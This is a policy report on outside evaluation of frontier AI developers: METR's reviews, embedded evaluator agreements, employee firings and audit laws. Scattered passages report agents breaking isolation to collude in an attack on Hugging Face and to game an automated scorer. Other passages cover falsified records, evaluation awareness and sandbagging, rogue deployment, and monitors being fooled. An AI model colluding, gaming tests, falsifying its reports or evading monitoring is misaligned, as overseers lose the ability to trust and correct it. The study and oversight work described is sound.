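| Access | Most capable internal models at four companies, and non-public information about their use | Unredacted sabotage report, and other non-public material | About 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, more than 70,000 of their messages and files, and nine OpenAI researchers |
| Duration | Covered February and March 2026 | About a month for the sabotage report | Six days on OpenAI's premises |
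| Staff | METR staff, including one who spent weeks inside Anthropic | METR staff | Two from METR and one from Redwood Research |
| Control over publication | Companies approved the release of their non-public evidence | METR published reviews of both the original and revised reports | OpenAI could redact any non-public information |

The Frontier Risk Report came out in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and METR examined both their released models and those they used internally to assess whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning they would run on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the evidence, including six sets of standard tests, eight open-ended challenges, and incidents the companies had reported privately. METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive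 to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going if the company made shutting it down a priority. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its agents. This was a forerunner of the longer arrangements that Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to in late 2026. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but METR thought that current models would find this very hard, because monitoring of the researcher's notes would have exposed the attempt almost immediately. This finding is more useful than a simple pass or fail, and METR would have struggled to reach it from outside.

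METR gave each company a private report, and the companies then approved which non-public evidence it could release, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's own summary. Because it covered four competitors at once, METR could describe a problem common to the industry without singling out the company that had been most open about it.

The reviews of Anthropic's reports were narrower. Anthropic argued that its models were safe enough, and METR judged whether the evidence supported that argument. In its March review of the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of the model's misbehaviour substantially contributing to a catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", though it considered some of the supporting claims weak. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and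 suspected there might be more.

The other review concerned the risk that AI would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in some field. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) objected that the survey was small, that its questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion on the company's evidence alone, but it accepted that the risk was very low because of its own tests and because there were no public reports that the model had automated any key field. It also assessed the changes it expected Anthropic to make. METR's updated *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still found the company's argument inadequate.

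METR published its reviews of the original reports alongside its reviews of the revised ones, and advised people to read the originals. This handles factual corrections well, because the company can improve its report but cannot erase the earlier criticism.

The Hugging Face investigation began on 29 July, a little over two weeks after the attack ended. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how an automated system would score their work. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as specified, so they looked for ways to cheat.

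OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, including one that OpenAI had asked them to add. The questions covered what the agents did and why. They did not cover three things a regulator or customer would want to know: how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the agents had compromised its security, and whether its proposed remedies were adequate. OpenAI says it brought in outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings of its own inquiry. METR did not check the report from that inquiry.

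OpenAI was quite generous within these limits. It had planned a single two-day visit, but invited the investigators back twice to work with more data after they pointed out gaps. However, the investigators could not query the model behind most of the attack or search OpenAI's systems directly. OpenAI also let them publish only thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, although their private report had contained more than a hundred. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions, an assurance that only someone who had seen the original could give.

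METR also acknowledged that it edited the report's emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, and that it worried throughout that harsh treatment might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. It stood by its conclusions, but unlike an air accident investigator, it had to consider whether companies would be willing to cooperate in future.

### Limits of the science

Even a completely independent auditor with full access could be wrong, because the methods for testing AI models are immature. Test results may not carry over to ordinary use. For example, a popular way to measure hacking ability is to give a model a puzzle that requires it to break into a practice system, but a model that is good at these puzzles may still fail against a real company's defences. Tests can also underestimate a model if the tester gives it poor instructions or too little time, and a more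 patient criminal may get a better result. Models may also have seen the test questions during training, in which case a high score reflects memory more than ability.

METR's finding about Anthropic's staff survey is an example of the same weakness outside a laboratory test. METR's earlier research had found that it is hard to get accurate answers to questions like whether a model has automated someone's work, even though they seem reasonable to ask.

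Another difficulty is that a model may detect that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. It might then behave well only for as long as the test lasts, or deliberately do badly so that its developer underestimates it. This was METR's main disagreement with Anthropic over Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's tests had found little misbehaviour, but METR thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the results.

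METR dealt with the uncertainty partly by looking at what had happened since the release. It would have been less confident in its conclusion about sabotage if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. This kind of evidence is not available when a developer is deciding whether to release a model, so an auditor who reports before release has to rely more heavily on tests, whose results evaluation awareness may distort.

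The amount of evidence is also a problem. The records of the Hugging Face attack were far too long for three people to read, so METR and Redwood had AI agents analyse them. The model they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, missed a large amount of data for one chart, and invented some differences between two sets of records. Its analysis also tended to take the point of view of the agents being studied, which made malicious behaviour seem more innocent than it was.

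METR did not catch the model lying but could not rule out that it had. About 7% of the records contained entries that the agents had falsified, although the cases METR found were small and easy to spot. The investigators checked what they could by hand, and believed a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. But no human team could have finished in the time available. If incidents keep growing in scale, auditors will probably have to depend on AI even more, and they will need a way to check it that doesn't rely on another model with the same faults.

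### The developers' view

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include frontier developers, describes three uses for outside assessors in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). They can confirm that a company did its own tests properly, use different methods to check the company's conclusions, or supply expertise and labour the company lacks. METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports are an example of the first use, and the Frontier Risk Report is mostly an example of the second. An assessor who only supplies extra labour is closer to a contractor than an auditor. A company that mentions "third-party testing" could mean any of the three.

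The Forum expects outside assessment to complement internal safety work but not replace it, because a company's own staff know its systems best. Brundage and colleagues agree on this point. The Forum also points out that few organisations are qualified to do these assessments, that there are no technical standards for them, and that repeating a company's tests can be slow and expensive. Repeating them exactly may be impossible, since models can give different answers to the same question and some of the methods are secret. These objections are fair, and they apply at least as strongly to the more ambitious audits that Brundage and colleagues want.

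The main disagreement is about who decides when a model is assessed and how thoroughly. The Forum says developers may use assessment "where appropriate", at the times and depths they judge most informative. It suggests that checking a few selected results may be enough for a model whose abilities are far from dangerous. But the developer usually makes the initial judgement about how dangerous a model is. If it underestimates the danger, by mistake or because it has a commercial reason to be optimistic, a dangerous model could receive only a light outside examination. Brundage and colleagues try to reduce this discretion with minimum levels of assessment, standard contracts and limits on a company's freedom to shop for a favourable auditor.

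### Knowledge and decisions

An audit gives outsiders knowledge that previously only the company had, or that nobody had. METR learned how four developers used their unreleased models, and the public learned that the developers' agents might be able to start a small rogue deployment. Outsiders could not have established that from published documents. The findings may also lead a company to do better work. For example, METR criticized Anthropic's staff survey and identified specific ways to improve it.

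METR had no say in what the companies did next. Claude Opus 4.6 had been public for weeks when METR reviewed the case for its safety, and METR's finding that some of Anthropic's evidence was inadequate did not oblige the company to withdraw the model. Even a body with a formal right to request an audit may not use it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external review of the company's risk reports, but the blogger thezvi pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August 2026 report.

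Other people can act on what an auditor finds. An insurer might charge more to cover a business that relies on an unaudited model, and Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits of the AI systems they buy, especially for health and defence. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, from the advocacy newsletter secureainow, argues that Congress should make outside evaluation mandatory. In the example of the developer that promised to block cyberattacks, an auditor that found the safeguards did not work would have good evidence that a release would break the promise. California's attorney general could use that evidence to seek a penalty after the release. But the auditor could not delay the release, and the attorney general might never hear of the finding unless the auditor's contract allowed it to publish.

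## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer for a period, with access to its internal systems and staff. Outside testers have usually had less access. In a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), OpenAI reported that it had given METR, Apollo Research and others early versions of its o3 model to test. Testers with that kind of access can learn what a model does, but not much about how the company trained it or what happens when staff use it. They are also unlikely to hear that somebody noticed a problem and ignored it. An embedded evaluator might find out all of this, depending on the terms. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let such evaluators in, and they spent the next two months negotiating what the evaluators could see and publish.

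### From pledges to agreements

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down and proposing that AI laboratories bring in outside evaluators. He said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied the same day that his company would do the same and promised evaluators "employee-like access" to its internal systems. Both men were responding to public alarm over the attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents.

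Neither pledge came with detailed terms. Later in September, Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, but the two companies had not yet agreed on what Faculty could see or how it would report.

On 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is one page long and voluntary, although President Trump called it "morally binding". It lists four safety measures, including independent evaluation, but doesn't specify how the evaluations should work. It would be hard to show that a company had broken the accord by hiring a sympathetic consultant for a week.

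Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, the day California sued it. Apollo tests models for deception, Transluce builds tools for examining AI systems, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. OpenAI wrote that the agreements supported its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The blogger thezvi noticed that the company did not mention Altman's pledge of employee-like access, which is much harder to meet than the accord.

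### What the evaluators can see

METR's agreement with Anthropic goes furthest. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models' networks. Withholding the design protects a trade secret, but it could be a problem if a design change made a model's behaviour harder to monitor. Anthropic has also encouraged its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

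Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators:

1. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
2. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact their reports, but they can challenge the redactions in public.
3. Those in the highest tier have employee-like access, with publication rights similar to the middle tier's.

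METR is the only evaluator in the highest tier. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the review. A probation period is reasonable for an organisation that has not handled a developer's secrets before. But Anthropic decides who moves up, so SecureBio has a reason not to annoy the company with its first review.

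OpenAI's agreements have narrower subjects, and each has its own terms.

| Evaluator | People, time and support | Access | Subject | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people; METR accepts no fee | Internal systems and staff, much as for Anthropic's own risk teams | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, by methods METR chooses | Anthropic has no veto but may make narrow redactions, which METR may dispute publicly |
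| SecureBio at Anthropic | One review under way | Limited information | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Anthropic must approve |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months; OpenAI supplies tools and compute | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and approved staff | Four agreed claims about models that might secretly work against OpenAI | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential information, and Apollo may explain the effect |
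| METR at OpenAI | METR accepts no fee | Records and saved versions of the model from one training run | Misbehaviour in that run, with METR setting the priorities | OpenAI may redact confidential information but lets evaluators disclose major redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, and about eight more planned for early 2027; OpenAI supplies tools and compute | Selected models, test results and approved staff | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | No public results about models that only OpenAI uses |
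| Goodfire at OpenAI | Interpretability researchers with Goodfire's own software | Internal models and training runs | Monitoring and debugging of training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

Apollo has the most clearly defined task. It will examine whether training gave models any incentive to subvert their developer, whether demanding tests can provoke them to do so, and whether they have tried to while working inside the company. It will also assess whether OpenAI could detect such plans in a model's reasoning. An unfavourable finding on any of these points would embarrass OpenAI. But OpenAI can withhold material from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, according to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.

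METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers the company's largest reinforcement learning run, training that rewards a model for doing tasks successfully. METR can decide what to look for in that run. It had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was "less expansive". METR had also asked to investigate incidents inside the company. The Hugging Face attack happened during a test, so an assessment of a single training run would have covered it only if the test was part of that run. OpenAI and METR have tentatively agreed to a second, broader assessment of the company's monitoring, but have not settled its scope.

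Goodfire's work looks more like consulting than oversight, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers to use. Better debugging may well make the models safer, but it doesn't help an outsider judge whether OpenAI is telling the truth.

Thezvi's most serious criticism is that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. None of these agreements would therefore settle the Midas Project's accusation about the missing risk tiers.

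Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the evaluators could see too little of daily life at OpenAI. She said that none of them had access to the company's internal Slack and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

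### What employees can tell an evaluator

Conversations with staff matter because evaluators can only request documents they suspect exist. An engineer might mention that a team rushed a test or argued about its result, and the evaluator would then know what to look for.

At OpenAI, Apollo can talk freely only to employees the company has approved in advance. If any other employee approaches Apollo, Apollo has to inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can ask OpenAI to approve more people, but the company would still know about the meeting before an unapproved employee could report something their manager would rather hide.

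Apollo also cannot publish information from a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an approved engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for two days in August. Apollo could ask for the system's records and, if they showed the gap, publish the finding, subject to redaction. If the records were missing or inaccessible, Apollo would have to ask OpenAI to attest to the engineer's account. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited Apollo's conclusions, but could not repeat what the engineer had said.

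There are good reasons for the rule. The engineer might be mistaken or have a grudge, and a formal statement from the company carries more weight than an informal remark. A false attestation might also become evidence against OpenAI in a case like California's. But the rule lets OpenAI keep its most awkward facts out of a report if nobody has written them down. Private interviews would help. In a proposal published the day before its agreement with Anthropic became public, METR asked developers to allow them.

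An employee's willingness to talk also depends on what happens to colleagues who do. Around the beginning of October, OpenAI fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He thought the real reason was that he had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said the company told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property,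 which he denied. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that, according to the letter the three published, he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that its investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what their letter described. It denied that the firings had anything to do with raising concerns. In the statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company also promised to continue its plans for outside assessors and agreed with the letter that the industry must preserve its ability to monitor models. It said it generally keeps individual employment matters private and did not specify what the three had done.

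The public can't tell which account is right. OpenAI may have had a legitimate complaint that it cannot describe without revealing more confidential material. It may also have used its confidentiality policy to remove people who were too open with outsiders. Either way, an employee who sees colleagues fired after working with METR, without knowing which conversation led to it, has a reason to say less to the next evaluator. The three warned in their letter that the firings were already having this effect, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

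SB 53 offers limited help because its whistleblower protection doesn't extend to reports made to an outside evaluator, even one working inside the company. A covered employee who told METR about a danger would also need to tell an official or a suitable person at the company to be sure of protection.

### Who controls what evaluators publish

Anthropic and OpenAI were promising editorial independence in public, but two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October the companies were privately seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees observe evaluators at work, and preventing an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. METR now has agreements with both companies, so if such a restriction exists, it must apply to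 individuals and not to whole organisations.

Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it was asking only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. One of Reuters' sources said the talks with Anthropic had already progressed by 8 October.

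The companies' fears are not unreasonable, because an organisation that holds secrets from several developers is an attractive target. In August 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later probed METR's infrastructure, though METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

The companies' replies and the sources' account could also both be true, because a developer with a broad right to redact may not need a veto. Almost everything an embedded evaluator learns is confidential in some sense, so the companies' control over a report depends on what counts as confidential and whether the evaluator can tell readers what is missing.

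An earlier pilot at OpenAI shows how restrictive the terms can be. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research tested the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. They could see internal code and documents, but were escorted on site and used OpenAI devices that stayed in the building. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could also redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The right to explain redactions is a clear improvement on these terms.

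A report that METR published on 5 November shows how much evaluators can learn from deep access and how much redactions can withhold from readers. METR spent about 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewing staff to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure might be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, again with great uncertainty. Outsiders could not have produced these estimates, which depended on results from unreleased models.

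Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its conclusions, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). For example, METR concluded that it had seen no major obstacle to continued progress over the next 12 months, though it said it was not confident about this. Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible obstacles, as thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A sceptical reader therefore cannot judge whether METR overlooked something.

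Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, acknowledged that the company had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that revealing what drove the acceleration would show competitors how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He also said the project began well before the embedded evaluations and was separate from them.

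The embedded team should face narrower redactions. But McCandlish's argument would also apply to anything the team finds about the pace of research, so a report on that subject would be a good test of the new terms.

In September, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish evidence as well as conclusions (Cotra 2026). She says that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify, and that nobody yet knows how to measure this risk reliably. She therefore wants evaluators to work more like scientists, who generate evidence about open questions, than like accountants, who check a company's figures. If evaluators publish their evidence, other developers can copy safety methods that work, scientists outside the industry can join the debate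 over standards, and readers can judge the evaluators themselves. Without that evidence, a careful investigation and a superficial one might end in the same reassuring sentence, and a company could easily find an evaluator willing to write it.

Cotra and McCandlish disagree more about what a competitor would learn than about principle. Cotra accepts some redactions to protect intellectual property, but she wants companies to be able to read one another's safety methods in enough detail to reproduce them. McCandlish does not want competitors to reproduce the methods that make research faster. Sharing the first kind of information often would not reveal the second. For example, a description of how a company monitors its agents would probably not help a rival train a better model. The two are hardest to separate when the risk is the acceleration of research itself, because the best evidence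 that research will keep speeding up is an explanation of why it has sped up so far.

### Whether the evaluators are independent

In September, evaluators set out their minimum conditions in an open letter: independent control over findings, broad access to AI laboratories and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks helped make modern AI possible. METR's agreement with Anthropic meets much of the demand for access and control over findings. OpenAI's agreements meet less of it because the company approves the employees evaluators can interview and some members of the evaluators' teams.

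Protection from retaliation is harder to write into a contract, because a developer can quietly punish a critical evaluator by offering less access next time. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know, explicitly or implicitly, that their privileged access has drawbacks. METR and Redwood felt this pressure when they edited their report on the Hugging Face attack.

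Anthropic writes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets this standard on fees, since it is funded by donations and accepts no payment for evaluations. But Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and "tokens", which are in effect free use of those models. METR uses them for its research and engineering as well as its evaluations, and its work would be harder without them.

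Accenture is a more awkward case because it would profit from businesses trusting Claude, while its subsidiary Faculty assesses whether Claude deserves that trust. In December 2025 Accenture announced a partnership with Anthropic under which it would train about 30,000 of its staff to use Claude and help its clients adopt the model. In Faculty's defence, Accenture has revenue of around $70 billion a year, so losing Anthropic's business would not threaten its survival, and Faculty would damage its reputation if it missed a serious problem. Marc Warner, Faculty's chief executive, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report. Accenture still has a conflict of interest, however, because a critical report could make its consultants' work harder to sell.

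Commercial ties may also complicate Goodfire's position at OpenAI. thezvi relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but if it might sell one day, it has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

In 2025 OpenAI's policy was to compensate assessors with money or subsidised compute whether or not their findings were favourable, according to the marketing firm Stan Ventures. This removes the most direct incentive to please the company, but assessors may still want another contract, and even those that take no money need the developer to give them access.

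### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares its arrangement to the way regulators place examiners permanently inside the largest banks. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, keeps teams of examiners on site. They read internal documents, get to know the staff and can follow a problem for months. An embedded evaluator has similar advantages over someone who visits for two days.

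The similarity mostly ends there, because federal law gives bank examiners the power to investigate all of a national bank's affairs and to question its officers under oath. Corruptly obstructing an examination is a crime. If the examiners find dangerous practices, their agency can order the bank to stop, impose fines and remove executives. The bank cannot choose a different examiner or put off the examination until the next year.

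METR has none of these powers. Suppose METR's team at Anthropic found that an internal model had been disabling its own monitoring, and that managers planned to keep using it. METR could raise the alarm inside the company and publish a report, perhaps with redactions. A bank examiner's agency could order a bank to stop an equivalent practice. If an Anthropic manager misled METR about the model, METR could criticise the company but could not punish anyone.

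METR's team is also smaller than the teams that examine large banks, and bank examiners have had decades to refine their methods. Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier developer. He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with the reading that comes with an employee's access.

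METR has an advantage over bank examiners because it can publish, and so can inform the public about problems it finds while embedded in a company. Bank examiners' reports are confidential, so depositors never see them, and examiners discuss problems only with the bank and the regulator.

Regulators with legal authority do not always use it. When Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve reviewed the 2023 collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, he found that supervisors had identified weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. Those supervisors could have required the fixes, whereas an embedded evaluator who sees a weakness in time can only try to persuade the company to act.

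### Whether the agreements shift power

METR has used its access to contradict a developer, which is the best evidence that these terms are a real advance. Alongside its November report, METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that the review came shortly before Anthropic's share sale, when the company had strong reasons to avoid bad publicity. METR did this work under its older arrangement, and the new agreement gives its embedded team firmer publication rights.

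Supporters also argue that there are no agreed standards for embedded evaluation, and that companies and evaluators can learn what works by trying it. The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin considers OpenAI's agreements reasonable if they are a first step towards broader ones. Thezvi is glad that OpenAI voluntarily accepted evaluations with credible partners, even though these fall short of what Altman promised.

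But OpenAI accepted this arrangement voluntarily and can change it. In about two months, Altman's pledge shrank from employee-like access to a set of short projects, and the company received some bad press but no penalty. Balesni recalled that in his last week at OpenAI he saw evaluators negotiating over small improvements in access, and asked colleagues why they were having these conversations when Altman had already promised so much. Korbak called the pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to "quietly walk back".

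The sceptics are right that Anthropic still has the power to make the decisions. METR cannot stop it from training or releasing a model, and Anthropic chose METR, wrote the tiers and could close the highest one. But because the arrangement was announced publicly, customers, legislators and Anthropic's own staff would notice if it removed six evaluators from its offices after a critical report, and many would assume that it had something to hide. A gradual reduction in access would attract less attention, especially if the evaluators feared that they would lose their remaining access if they complained. Their right to describe the limits of their access in public is therefore one of the most valuable terms they have won.

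Anthropic and OpenAI could make their promises harder to abandon by writing them into the frameworks that SB 53 obliges them to follow. If Anthropic put METR's access and publication rights into its framework, it could face a civil penalty for cutting them off without revising the document. But the penalty would be small for a company of its size, and Anthropic could still revise the framework as long as it published the change and its reasons. Only a law requiring developers to admit evaluators could take away their choice over access.

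## Laws that require outside assessment, and what follows a bad finding

Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily give outside evaluators access. In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require every large frontier developer to have an annual outside audit. The European Union achieves nearly the same result through a code of practice that most leading developers have signed. Both sets of rules call for an assessment but mostly leave the developer to find an assessor.

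California and the sponsors of a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, have started by setting rules for the assessors. Under their approach, a government licenses or approves private bodies, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), that it judges competent and independent enough to check AI developers.

| | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code of practice | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | FRONTIER Act |
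|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status, November 2026 | Law | Act is law; code is voluntary | Law | Bill in a House committee |
| Who is covered | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations and yearly revenue above $500 million | Providers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations | AI auditors; no developer has to hire one | Audit: at least $1 billion of AI spending in three years. IVO: at least $10 billion |
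| What is assessed | Compliance with the law, and internal controls | The model's systemic risks | Risks of an AI system, or controls needed to comply with state law | Audit: compliance with the developer's framework. IVO: whether its precautions are adequate |
| Who selects the assessor | Developer | Developer; the Commission can also appoint experts | Whoever commissions the work | Developer; for the IVO, from licensed bodies |
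| Who sees the report | Public and state officials, with redactions | EU AI Office; sometimes a public summary | The company under audit | Audit: public and officials, redacted. IVO: officials in full, public redacted |
| Start | January 2028 | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 | IVO criteria by January 2028; auditor registry by January 2029 | Audit: a year after enactment. IVO: a year after the first suitable licence |
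| Main penalty | $1 million, then up to $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Auditor loses its designation or registration | $1 million per violation per day |

### Illinois's annual audit

Illinois's SB 315 follows California's SB 53 closely and adds the audit requirement that California's legislators had removed. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that neither California nor New York requires an audit.

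The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to report whether the developer substantially complied with its duties to publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models and avoid misleading statements. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the executives responsible for the framework have the authority to carry it out. But the law, like SB 53, sets no standard for the framework, so a developer could pass the audit with a weak one.

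The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor has a right to all "materials" it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, although the developer may require the auditor to read them on site and take no notes. The law does not mention interviews with staff or access to computer systems, so a developer might argue that an auditor could read the records of a safety test but not question the engineer who ran it.

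Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy, and the developer may keep its redactions even when they ask for access. Brundage and colleagues wanted the auditor to tell the public whether the summary was fair. Illinois doesn't require this, so nobody who has seen the full report has to confirm that the version officials read represents it fairly.

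Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the penalties at $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, and only the attorney general can seek them. The law expressly bars private enforcement, according to Wilson Sonsini. A bad audit therefore has no automatic legal consequence, but it would make it easier for the attorney general to prepare a complaint, because the auditor has to describe each material deviation from the law's requirements and the reason for it.

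### The European Union's code of practice

The EU's AI Act applies to companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe, wherever they are based. Its strictest duties concern models with systemic risk, meaning risk serious enough to affect the European market or public as a whole. Providers must evaluate these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act does not require an outsider to do the evaluation.

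The code of practice fills much of that gap. Independent experts drafted it, and the European Commission published it in July 2025 as a way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators examine their models for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. They can skip the outside evaluation if the new model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if they searched early for a qualified evaluator and could not find one. In the second case, the developer has to allow for the extra uncertainty in its own assessment. This exception could matter a good deal while so few organisations can do the work.

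OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A developer that does not sign must still obey the Act, but it can propose other ways to show compliance. The code's promise to use outside evaluators is therefore weaker than the Illinois audit, which a developer cannot decline.

The EU has stronger inspection powers than Illinois. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents and evaluate a model itself. It can also appoint independent experts to do the evaluation, so the regulator, not the developer, chooses them. A provider that refuses them access risks a fine. Signatories to the EU's code of practice send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, including any available reports by outside evaluators, but the public may see only a summary.

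### Regulatory markets

IVOs come from an idea that the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's co-founders, developed in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) and an earlier paper. They argued that governments lack the expertise and speed to write detailed rules for AI, while companies that regulate themselves answer to nobody. Their alternative has four steps:

1. The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum rate of accidents.
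2. It licenses private regulators that can show how they would achieve it.
3. It requires companies to buy the services of a licensed regulator, which they can choose.
4. It checks the results and withdraws the licences of regulators whose clients fall short.

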